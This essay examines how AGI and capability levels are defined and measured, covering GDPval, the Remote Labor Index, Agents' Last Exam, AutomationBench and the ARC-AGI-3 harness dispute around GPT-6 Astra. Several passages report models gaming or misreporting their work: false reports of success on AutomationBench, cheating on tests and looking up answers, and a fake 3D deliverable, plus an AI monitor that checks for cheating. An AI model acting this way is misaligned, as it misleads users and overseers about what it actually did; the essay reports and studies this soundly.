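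The result is a profile, such as the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for memory. Scores aren't averaged across faculties, so a high score in one can't obscure a low score in another. Each score should also have error bars, because a model may answer the same question differently on another try and a task may not isolate the faculty it is supposed to measure.

Few adults would score above the median on all ten faculties, even though that profile sounds like an ordinary adult's. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would have it. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one in eleven would. A system with this profile would therefore be more evenly capable than most people in the sample.

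The two proposals also differ on tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds that use a strength to hide a weakness "capability contortions", such as a long context window in place of long-term memory, or a search engine in place of reliable recall. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the same tools to the people it is compared with. An assistant that saved notes and reread them the next day could then get credit for memory. They admit that this creates problems, since a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can go online.

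Hendrycks and colleagues reply that workarounds are inefficient and fail when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated context. Longer tests could settle much of this disagreement. If an assistant can use a correction from three weeks ago as reliably as a human colleague, it matters little to the user whether the correction was stored in its weights or in a file. An assistant that can't do this should score badly under either proposal.

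The profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are hypothetical, because good tests for many of the faculties didn't exist yet. Google held a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, it checks whether a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. A model can report its uncertainty accurately and still answer anyway. The team tested eight models from four families on mathematics, logic and facts.

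Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games, won a prize for executive functions. In one game, the player gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm, and the goal changes partway through. zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, describes a run in which Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. Haiku's output described this as a critical mistake, but the model then kept building because it had already started. Another game is a battle between creatures whose strengths the player has to discover. Some models did badly at it, though all five people who tried the games found them trivial.

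Five people are far too few to calculate a percentile, and they were not a representative sample. The competition has produced useful tests, but building a DeepMind profile also requires hundreds of adults to take them under the same conditions as the models. zxsimon adds that a model's scores depend on the prompt, as GPT-4's score did on the bar exam.

### Human parts in a machine

Both proposals divide intelligence into parts that researchers found by studying people. Hendrycks and colleagues justify this by pointing out that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. If AGI means matching a person, it is reasonable to check a machine against a list of what people can do, however the machine works inside.

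To predict how a score will rise, forecasters need to know which abilities improve together and which one limits the others. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory describes how abilities vary among people, and there are good reasons to doubt that they vary the same way among AI systems.

Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people. Like school exams, it may miss abilities that nearly everyone has, because a test on which everyone gets full marks can't correlate with anything. GPT-5 scored as if it remembered nothing at all, but psychologists' memory tests mostly show who remembers more and were never meant to detect a total absence of memory.

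Some of GPT-5's weaknesses also affect several of the ten abilities at once. It got full marks for working memory with text, a quarter of the marks with images and none with sound. A person with an excellent memory for words would rarely be that bad with pictures. At least 16 of GPT-5's 43 missing points are for tasks with images or sound. These points are spread over three abilities, and the same weakness probably affects a fourth. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, when they get the puzzles as text. The test is meant to measure reasoning, as it does in people, but it seems to measure largely how well these models interpret images. This is the problem of measurement invariance again, and it means one cause can lower several scores that the total counts separately.

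Running a factor analysis on AI models instead of people would help only a little. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used to train them. Larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so the analysis would produce a strong general factor. An analysis of children of different ages would produce one too, because older children run faster and know more words, even though running and vocabulary are different abilities.

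These objections apply less to DeepMind's list. It draws on brain imaging, experiments and studies of patients as well as on differences among people, and Burnell and colleagues call it a starting point. They expect some human faculties won't matter for machines, and that machines will have others that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. zxsimon goes further and doubts that "cognitive abilities" is the right term for what language models have, though the models often behave as if they had such abilities.

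Developers could test the premise more directly by improving only one part of a model, such as its vision, and seeing which of the ten scores change. If reasoning, working memory and speed all rose along with vision, forecasters would do better to track perception than to treat the four as separate obstacles.

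## Whether scores and levels predict performance at real work

An employer deciding whether to give a job to an AI system needs to know whether the work will be good enough to use. Since late 2025, several groups have tested this by giving AI systems the kind of work that companies pay people to do.

### Deliverables and freelance projects

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 mostly computer-based occupations, such as editors, compliance officers and real estate agents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They judged 47.6 percent of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best-performing model when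 GDPval launched, to be at least as good as the professional's.

The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They also agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. Still, a score near 50 percent against experienced professionals was remarkable. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent by February 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since run GDPval tasks on newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, but it ranks models against one another without using the professionals' work, so its results can't show how much the newer models have improved on that score.

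*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each came with the client's brief, the input files and the product the freelancer delivered. The projects took people 29 hours on average and cost about $630. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as being at least as good as the freelancer's.

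The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Those six made up 1.2 percent of the total value, so they were worth less than the average project. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. One video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

The score has risen from 2.5 to 41.3 percent, doubling about every three months on average. Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On the November 10 ranking, Fable 5.2 led with 41.3 percent and Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3 percent (Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026)). The score can't keep doubling this fast, because two more doublings would take it past 100 percent.

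The increase came partly from better models and partly from changes in how the agents were set up. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The 2.5 percent figure therefore probably understated what even the models of 2025 could do. An employer could set up an agent in the same way, so the later figures are a better guide to what AI can do.

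GPT-5.2's performance varied widely with the kind of work tested. Its high-effort version matched or beat professionals on 71 percent of GDPval tasks, which would suggest at least a "Competent" system on Google DeepMind's scale, but GPT-5.2 scored 2.5 percent on the RLI. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, while RLI projects often call for video, music or 3D models and take people about four times as long.

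### Workflows that a script can grade

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so two newer tests use mainly scripts for grading. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, built from projects that had taken experts days or weeks. The best system at launch, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, fully completed 24.0 percent of the 152 public tasks. Codex is a harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

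The same combination scores 82 percent on Terminal-Bench, a set of about 100 tasks that agents do by typing commands. It scored only 23.3 percent on the 105 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that also don't require a graphical desktop, so trouble with windows and menus can't explain most of the difference. When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of another system, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach.

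Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 45.9 percent of 122 tasks fully completed. The set of tasks has changed, so part of the gain over earlier scores may come from that change. With partial credit, the model scores 77.4 percent, which is the more useful number only if someone can easily finish an incomplete job.

*AutomationBench* tests agents on office routines that span several applications. In one task, a video meeting clashes with a calendar event, and the agent must find the company's policy on priorities, reschedule the right one and tell the team. Shepard and Salimans (2026), who both work at the automation company Zapier, based the tasks on requests from its customers. A script checks only whether the right data ended up in the right places. Opus 4.7 scored highest at launch, with 9.9 percent.

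| Test | Work | Judge | Best at launch | Best later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | professional deliverables, 220 compared | experts in the occupation | 47.6% (October 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | three human evaluators | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 152 public tasks, later 122 | mostly scripts | 24.0% (June 2026) | 45.9% (late 2026) |
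| AutomationBench | over 600 private office workflows | scripts | 9.9% (April 2026) | — |

Scores on AutomationBench are low partly because Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder when models solved them too easily. Opus's 9.9 percent is therefore not an estimate of how much office work AI can do. The models also often solved different tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6 percent but failed 71 percent of the tasks that Opus solved. Together they solved about 17 percent, but a company would benefit from this only if it could tell which model to use for each task.

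### Developers and maintainers

In all these tests AI works alone, whereas most people use it as an assistant. METR studied its use as an assistant in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, and afterwards the developers still thought it had made them about 20 percent faster.

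In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, developers from the first trial instead took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less, although both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the real benefit is probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, so it probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most.

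In another study, from March 2026, METR examined the quality of AI-written code. SWE-bench, the set of real software engineering tasks, uses automatic tests to check whether a model's change to a program works. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three SWE-bench projects. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected the original human solutions.

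The rejections show that a SWE-bench score of 60 percent doesn't mean an agent solved 60 percent of the problems to a maintainer's satisfaction. But the agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after a review, so the models may have been capable of writing acceptable code.

### From a higher score to time saved

AutomationBench shows unusually clearly how much missing context matters. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 1.5 percent on the full benchmark but 97 percent on simple workflows with explicit instructions. When Shepard and Salimans added hints to the hard tasks about which functions to call and what information to look for, Haiku scored around 80 to 100 percent. Most of the difficulty was in working out what to do and where to look, which an employee also has to do, often by asking a colleague.

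GDPval largely removes this difficulty by putting everything the model needs to know in the prompt. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance got worse when they supplied less context. They also left out work that depends on talking to other people or on knowledge that nobody has written down. A model could therefore improve a lot on GDPval without getting better at finding out what a client wants.

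Benchmarks tend to leave out tasks with unclear goals because they are hard to score. Sun and colleagues would reject "design an RPG game with monsters", for example, because nobody can check the result objectively. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since a script can compare the copy with the original. A games studio might pay for either, but deciding what would be fun to play is usually the harder part of the job. Mazeika and colleagues similarly had to exclude tutoring and project management. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares agent benchmarks with the wider labour market and finds systematic mismatches between the areas developers focus on and those where people work and create economic value.

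Even a model that usually succeeds may save little time, because someone has to check its work. Suppose a person tries the model first and redoes the task if the result is bad. The expected time is

time = checking + (1 − success rate) × doing it yourself.

Suppose a model succeeds at 47.6 percent of seven-hour GDPval tasks, and a person spends an hour checking each result and redoes the failures. The average time per task is then 1 + 0.524 × 7 ≈ 4.7 hours, about a third less than without the model. If checking took three and a half hours, the average would be 7.2 hours, slightly more than without the model. An hour is probably optimistic, since GDPval's graders needed more than that for the average comparison, and checking can take much longer when a mistake is hard to find in a large program or a contract.

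The formula also assumes that the person notices every failure, but the model's own report does little to reveal them. On AutomationBench, 72 percent of Opus's failures, 84 percent of GPT-5.4's and 91 percent of Gemini's came with a false report of success. In a typical case, the model processed most of a list of 12 emails and then reported that all of them were done.

A model can also save time without producing something useful. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes a biology evaluation in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

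### Errors that add up

Long jobs give small mistakes more chances to matter. If a job has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and any mistake ruins the result, the whole job succeeds only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent

of the time. The relation between the two percentages is far from straight:

| Success on each step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
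| 99% | 82% |

An improvement from 80 to 90 percent on a benchmark of single steps would look impressive, but the model would still fail at nearly nine out of ten multi-step jobs. A smaller gain later, from 95 to 99 percent, would more than double the number of jobs it finished. Someone who looked only at the single-step scores would probably overestimate how much the first improvement helped with whole jobs and underestimate the second.

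This calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can find and fix its own mistakes. If it caught half of them, its success rate per step would rise from 95 to 97.5 percent, and it would complete the job 60 percent of the time. The critic agent in the newer RLI runs is meant to help with this, and the Center for AI Safety says it improves the results.

A job that takes a person longer doesn't necessarily have more steps at which an AI could fail. On the RLI, AI success rates don't fall as human working time rises. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't yet transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. METR's time horizon measures difficulty by human working time, so it fits the RLI badly, though it works fairly well for software.

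### Whether a pass was earned

Models sometimes pass a test by breaking its rules. The UK AI Security Institute counts it as cheating when a model goes beyond a task's permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It uses another AI model to check the records of each run for cheating, and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, has found agents looking up the answers to tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. Developers look things up at work too, but they can't look up the solution to a new fault if nobody has written it yet.

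Strong models cheat too. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. If two models have the same score, one may therefore have gained more of it by cheating. But subtracting the cheating rate from a score wouldn't correct it, because an attempt to cheat may fail, and a model may cheat more on one kind of task than another.

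Human judges make some tricks harder, but they have to look closely. For one RLI project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and deliver realistic pictures of it. The picture it delivered would have impressed a judge who opened nothing else, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was a malformed shape without surface detail.

### Do the scores predict each other?

If benchmark scores predict usefulness, models that do better on one realistic test should also do better on another. The table compares seven models with scores on both Agents' Last Exam and the RLI. The first four models' Agents' Last Exam scores are from the original version, and the other three are from version 1.1.

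| Model | Agents' Last Exam | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 6.3% |
| Fable 5 | 22.0% | 15.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 14.1% | 4.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.2% | 17.1% |

A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. If we treat the two versions of Agents' Last Exam as one test, the correlation for all seven models is 0.89. This is weaker evidence of prediction than it looks, because the newer models beat the older ones on both tests, and any two measures that rise over time will correlate. The orders match exactly within the newer group, but the correlation within the older group is only 0.4, because GPT-5.5 came first on one test and third on the other.

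Groups of three or four models are far too small to settle the question, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam is about three tasks. In these groups, the scores predicted that the next generation would be better at freelance projects, but they would have misled a client choosing between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

Some of the disagreement comes from the harness. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.4 completed 7.2 percent of tasks in Codex and 20.5 percent in OpenClaw, an open-source alternative. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model usually matters about three times as much as the choice among good harnesses, but GPT-5.4 is an exception, and the gap between its two scores is large enough to reorder a ranking. A newer model can also improve on one test and get worse on another. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored 19 points higher than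 GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but 4 points lower on DeepSWE, another coding test.

The Center for AI Safety ran a more controlled test of prediction when it tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. It adjusted the AI judge until its results matched the human ones for four earlier models, then applied it to two new ones. The AI judge ranked the models nearly as people did, with a correlation of 0.90, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent when people gave it 6.3 percent. It judged poorly how much of the work a model could do. Anyone forecasting that AI will take over a job at a certain score has to get that amount right.

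### Ability and adoption

By late 2026 AI systems were much better at whole pieces of work than a year before, and the RLI results would be hard to explain otherwise. But a score of 41.3 percent on the RLI doesn't mean that AI systems can do 41.3 percent of remote work, let alone "most economically valuable work", the standard in OpenAI's Charter, because the index has no projects that involve working in a team or dealing with a client and covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

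Slow adoption can't explain the remaining failures on these tests, because nobody has to approve a budget, retrain staff or worry about a lawsuit before the agent starts an RLI project. Fable 5.2 fails 58.7 percent of the projects because either the model or the software around it isn't good enough yet.

Epoch AI has tested whether AI can do its own staff's work. The staff study AI for a living and would like to hand over some of their tasks, so reluctance is unlikely to be an obstacle. In February, Anson Ho, a senior researcher, tried to automate his own tasks, and AI failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to other regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on average. Hong later tested six models, and none met the standard for an employee. A model that scores 65 percent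 on a rubric may produce a useful first draft, but the score doesn't mean that it can do 65 percent of the jobs.

Adoption does matter for how soon any of this shows up in wages or output. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, partly because firms had to reorganise. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was already shifting as AI use grew. AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours of work. So clients are changing what they buy, but this doesn't mean they are buying less human work.

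One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. By that definition, Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, and its remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors. But the definition deliberately excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. A system could therefore meet it while employers still needed people for the rest of the job.

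### The case for a delay

There is a good argument that benchmarks do predict usefulness, but that high scores come before the models are useful. In October 2025 the best model matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tidy, well-explained tasks, while the best agent could do almost none of the RLI's longer projects. About a year later, the best model matched freelancers on 41.3 percent of the RLI projects. It was wrong to conclude from the GDPval result that AI could already replace professionals, or from the RLI result that it wouldn't get close for many years.

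Software development seems to have followed a similar pattern. Coding scores were already rising fast in early 2025, when AI was slowing down the experienced developers in METR's study. By the follow-up study, AI was probably speeding them up. One reason to expect this pattern is that errors accumulate across the steps of a job, so improving single steps produces few finished jobs until the steps become very reliable.

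Brand and Burnham also expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but mostly as assistants. They think a model with top marks on GDPval and the RLI would change professional work much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. On this view, the scores could predict fairly well how much work people will hand over, even if they don't reliably predict when a company could do without those people.

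The delay is hard to use in a forecast because it comes from two results, a year apart, on two different tests, one of which gained better software and longer time limits during that time. The delay could be much longer for work that depends on negotiating with a client or remembering a project for months. No test in the table measures either ability, so forecasters don't yet have a first score from which to measure the delay.

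## What a definition of a capability level must specify

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Business Standard notes that Huang had already said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, and that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI.

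AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, so their statements cannot be checked. If Huang had named a test in March, anyone could have run it on the models available then and again on Astra to see what had changed.

### One model, two scores

Much of the dispute was about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. Players get no instructions and must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The score therefore depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, as well as on whether it finishes. About 500 members of the public played the games, and ARC Prize set the human figure for each level at the median number of actions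 among those who completed it.

Earlier models could hardly play at all. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra with two different harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
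|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two harnesses differ in what they keep from earlier steps. Astra reasons privately before each action. The standard harness discards this reasoning after the action, so Astra carries forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning, and when the history gets too long, it compresses the history instead of cutting off the oldest part.

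The headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent come from different effort settings. At high effort, the gap between the harnesses is 45 points. With the adapter, effort hardly changes the score, probably because the model no longer has to work out the game again at every turn.

Other models' scores also depend on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when it kept its reasoning and compressed its history. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. Opus 5 was not launched as the start of a new era, but anyone who takes 99.9 percent as proof that Astra is AGI would have to say the same of Opus 5.

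Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, is 62.7 percent against 7.8 percent, which is still a very large increase.

### Which harness is right?

OpenAI argues for the harness that preserves reasoning because it trains its models to work that way and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A customer who wants to know what Astra can do will probably use it with its reasoning preserved. This harness also makes the comparison with people fairer, because the human testers remembered what they had just been thinking.

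ARC Prize argues for the standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface. If each developer brings its own software, the test partly measures the skill of the developer's engineers. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions and decide for itself what to write down.

Both arguments are good. The adapter is better for finding out what someone can do with the product, while comparisons between models should use the standard harness. The standard harness isn't perfectly neutral, since discarding a model's earlier reasoning lowers its score more if it was trained to rely on that reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

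ARC Prize also tried a third harness, which let Astra write and run its own programs. For one maze game, Astra built a route finder, then added software to predict where the guards would go. ARC Prize warns against comparing these results with those of the human testers, who had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

With the adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, but ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. So ARC Prize treats solving the games as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Astra had not yet solved them with the standard harness.

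### Three verdicts on Astra

The AGI Society left open whether Astra is AGI. It says no generally accepted empirical test exists, and it compared Astra's results with many proposed tests, from Alan Turing's imitation game to autonomous driving. Nobody had tested Astra on some of the abilities these proposals cover. The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from a more capable internal model, and Astra then formalised and verified it.

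Forrester, a research and advisory firm, decided that Astra does qualify. Its report, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, applies criteria that it had published in August 2025, which require a system to build software tools, learn new skills and collaborate. Forrester counts Astra's maze programs as tool-building. It passes Astra only narrowly on learning, because the model doesn't retain what it learns from one session to the next. On collaboration, it says that current models can clarify a goal by asking questions, "if unreliably".

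Forrester was right to write its criteria down a year in advance rather than decide after seeing the scores. But it defines AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains, while its first stage, "competent AGI", requires only effective work in one specific domain under close supervision. A system can therefore reach the first stage of AGI without being general or autonomous. Forrester also judges that Astra narrowly meets two of the three criteria, but doesn't explain why that is enough.

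The third standard comes from a bet between Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who agreed on ten tasks in December 2024. They write in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success on eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Four are tasks they would expect ordinary adults to manage: following a new film, following a new novel, writing a short biography without making things up, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert's skill: writing sound legal briefs and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turning mathematical proofs from the literature into a form a computer can check.

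Only six tasks are at the ordinary or expert level, so a system needs at least two of the hardest four to reach eight, and a good lawyer who also programmed superbly would fail. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which is fair if the bet is used as a definition. Marcus and Brundage don't quite use it that way. They say that passing would be strong evidence of generality, which leaves open what a score of five would mean.

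*On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread, quotes Marcus as writing after Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. That may partly be because nobody had set up the tests. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, and its results on unfamiliar games to the fourth. The bet is about what is technically feasible by the end of 2027, so the judges could still give credit for a task that no company has attempted.

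The table shows how much each standard settles in advance.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | Forrester's first stage | Marcus–Brundage bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | unfamiliar puzzle games | three broad abilities, no fixed tasks | ten described tasks |
| Human comparison | median player who finished the level | none | from ordinary adults to Nobel winners |
| Reliability | no separate requirement | not stated | "reliably" for some; 20 out of 20 for proofs |
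| Harness | two, with separate scores | any | some tailoring allowed |
| Time and cost | cost published with each score | work lasting days | about $1 million of computing and 10 person-weeks per task |
| Combining results | one score for all games | not stated | eight of ten |
| Revision | new numbered versions | not stated | published amendments; judges have the last word |

### What the case shows a definition must fix

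A definition has to describe the full population of tasks that the test is supposed to represent, because the choice of tasks could have settled the argument about Astra either way. With the same harness, Astra beat Sol by 55 points on ARC-AGI-3, but the two models tied at 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Someone independent should sample the test tasks from that population after the developer has finished the system. A published list like Marcus and Brundage's is easier to understand, but developers can prepare for it.

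The choice of people to compare with matters just as much. ARC Prize's 500 testers support at least two meanings of "human level". People can solve every environment, which suggests that human level is 100 percent. But OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored only 48 percent on the public games. By that standard, even Astra's 62.7 percent would beat the average person, although it came from a different set of games. The efficiency baseline is different again because it excludes everyone who didn't complete the level.

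A definition that requires reliability must specify a number of attempts as well as a success rate. Marcus and Brundage later specified that a system must convert the proofs in 20 papers and get all 20 right. A system that succeeds on 97 percent of papers would pass this test only 54 percent of the time, since 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54. A system with a true success rate of 86 percent would still pass about one time in twenty, so a pass is decent evidence that the rate is above 86 percent, but it doesn't show that the system never fails.

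The definition should also specify which attempt counts. Astra's 99.9 percent is the best of six results, but this makes little difference because the other five were all above 96. If scores on a test varied randomly between runs with a standard deviation of five points, the best of six runs would typically be about six points above the average.

A definition must specify who supplies the harness, which tools it includes, whether people get similar tools, and whether the developer may change it between tasks. It must also specify what counts as one system. Otherwise a company could claim that AI had passed by combining a proof by one model, a game score by another and a legal brief by a third.

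A definition must also specify how much money and human help a system may use to succeed. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or less than $18 per completed game. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for more than 1,000 completed games. Marcus and Brundage allow far more, about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A lawyer could write several briefs in ten weeks without any AI, so the judges would have to check whether the AI or the person had done the work.

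Before the results are known, the definition must also specify whether it uses an average, a majority or a weakest-link rule, because these can put the same system at very different levels.

Finally, definitions and results both change. The Next Web reports that OpenAI altered five figures in its launch post after publishing it, including Astra's hallucination rate, which it changed from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and then back. Marcus and Brundage relaxed their proof task after a mathematician objected that it was badly designed, and they openly acknowledged the change. Revisions are often improvements, but readers need to know which version of a definition a system met. A new rule should apply only to systems tested after it was introduced, so that nobody can change the threshold after seeing which systems are close to it.

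### Five criteria from outside the dispute

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published a framework for judging definitions of AGI three months before Astra's launch. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. Operationalizability: competent people could agree on whether a system had met the definition.
2. Generality: breadth is part of the definition, and nobody can narrow the list of domains after seeing the results.
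3. Autonomy: the definition states whether the system must set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts.
4. Reference standard: the definition names the people, or other standard, to compare with.
5. Procedural stability: the rule keeps its meaning over time, and changes leave a record.

Aguilera Briones describes a separate audit, which covers who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. The audit doesn't produce a score, because a company's financial interest in a definition doesn't make the definition wrong.

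None of the five types of definition in the study gets a high rating on every criterion. Definitions based on human cognitive tests and definitions based on how efficiently a system learns, such as ARC Prize's, do best, both with high ratings for operationalizability, generality and reference standard. The popular definition of AGI as AI that outperforms people at many tasks does worst. It lets whoever makes the claim choose both the tasks and the people, and it is rated low on everything except operationalizability.

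The framework covers autonomy and commercial interest, which are easy to miss in the Astra dispute. Brockman and Huang didn't say how autonomous an AGI must be, and both had a commercial interest in the answer. But the framework's first criterion is too coarse to reveal the harness problem. Aguilera Briones rates ARC Prize's approach high because it has a concrete benchmark, yet competent people running that benchmark on one model got 62.7 and 99.9 percent. A definition must therefore address reliability, harness, cost and the rule for combining results separately. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, did all the ratings alone and calls for independent tests, so another rater might well disagree about some of the ratings.

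### A sample level and its loopholes

The following definition of a level called "competent remote worker, version 1" is meant to specify all of these points. A system reaches the level if it meets seven conditions.

1. After the developer submits the system, an independent body picks 20 occupations at random from those that people do mainly on a computer, and 100 recent paid assignments from each.
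2. A person with at least three years in the occupation does each assignment too. Judges who don't know which is which decide whether the system's work is at least as good.
3. The system works without supervision and gets one attempt at each assignment.
4. The developer supplies one harness for all 2,000 assignments, and the people get equivalent software. The system may ask the client questions, as the person may.
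5. The system takes no longer than the person and costs no more than the person's fee.
6. The system succeeds on at least 80 assignments in every occupation.
7. Any change to the rules creates a new version, which applies only to systems submitted later.

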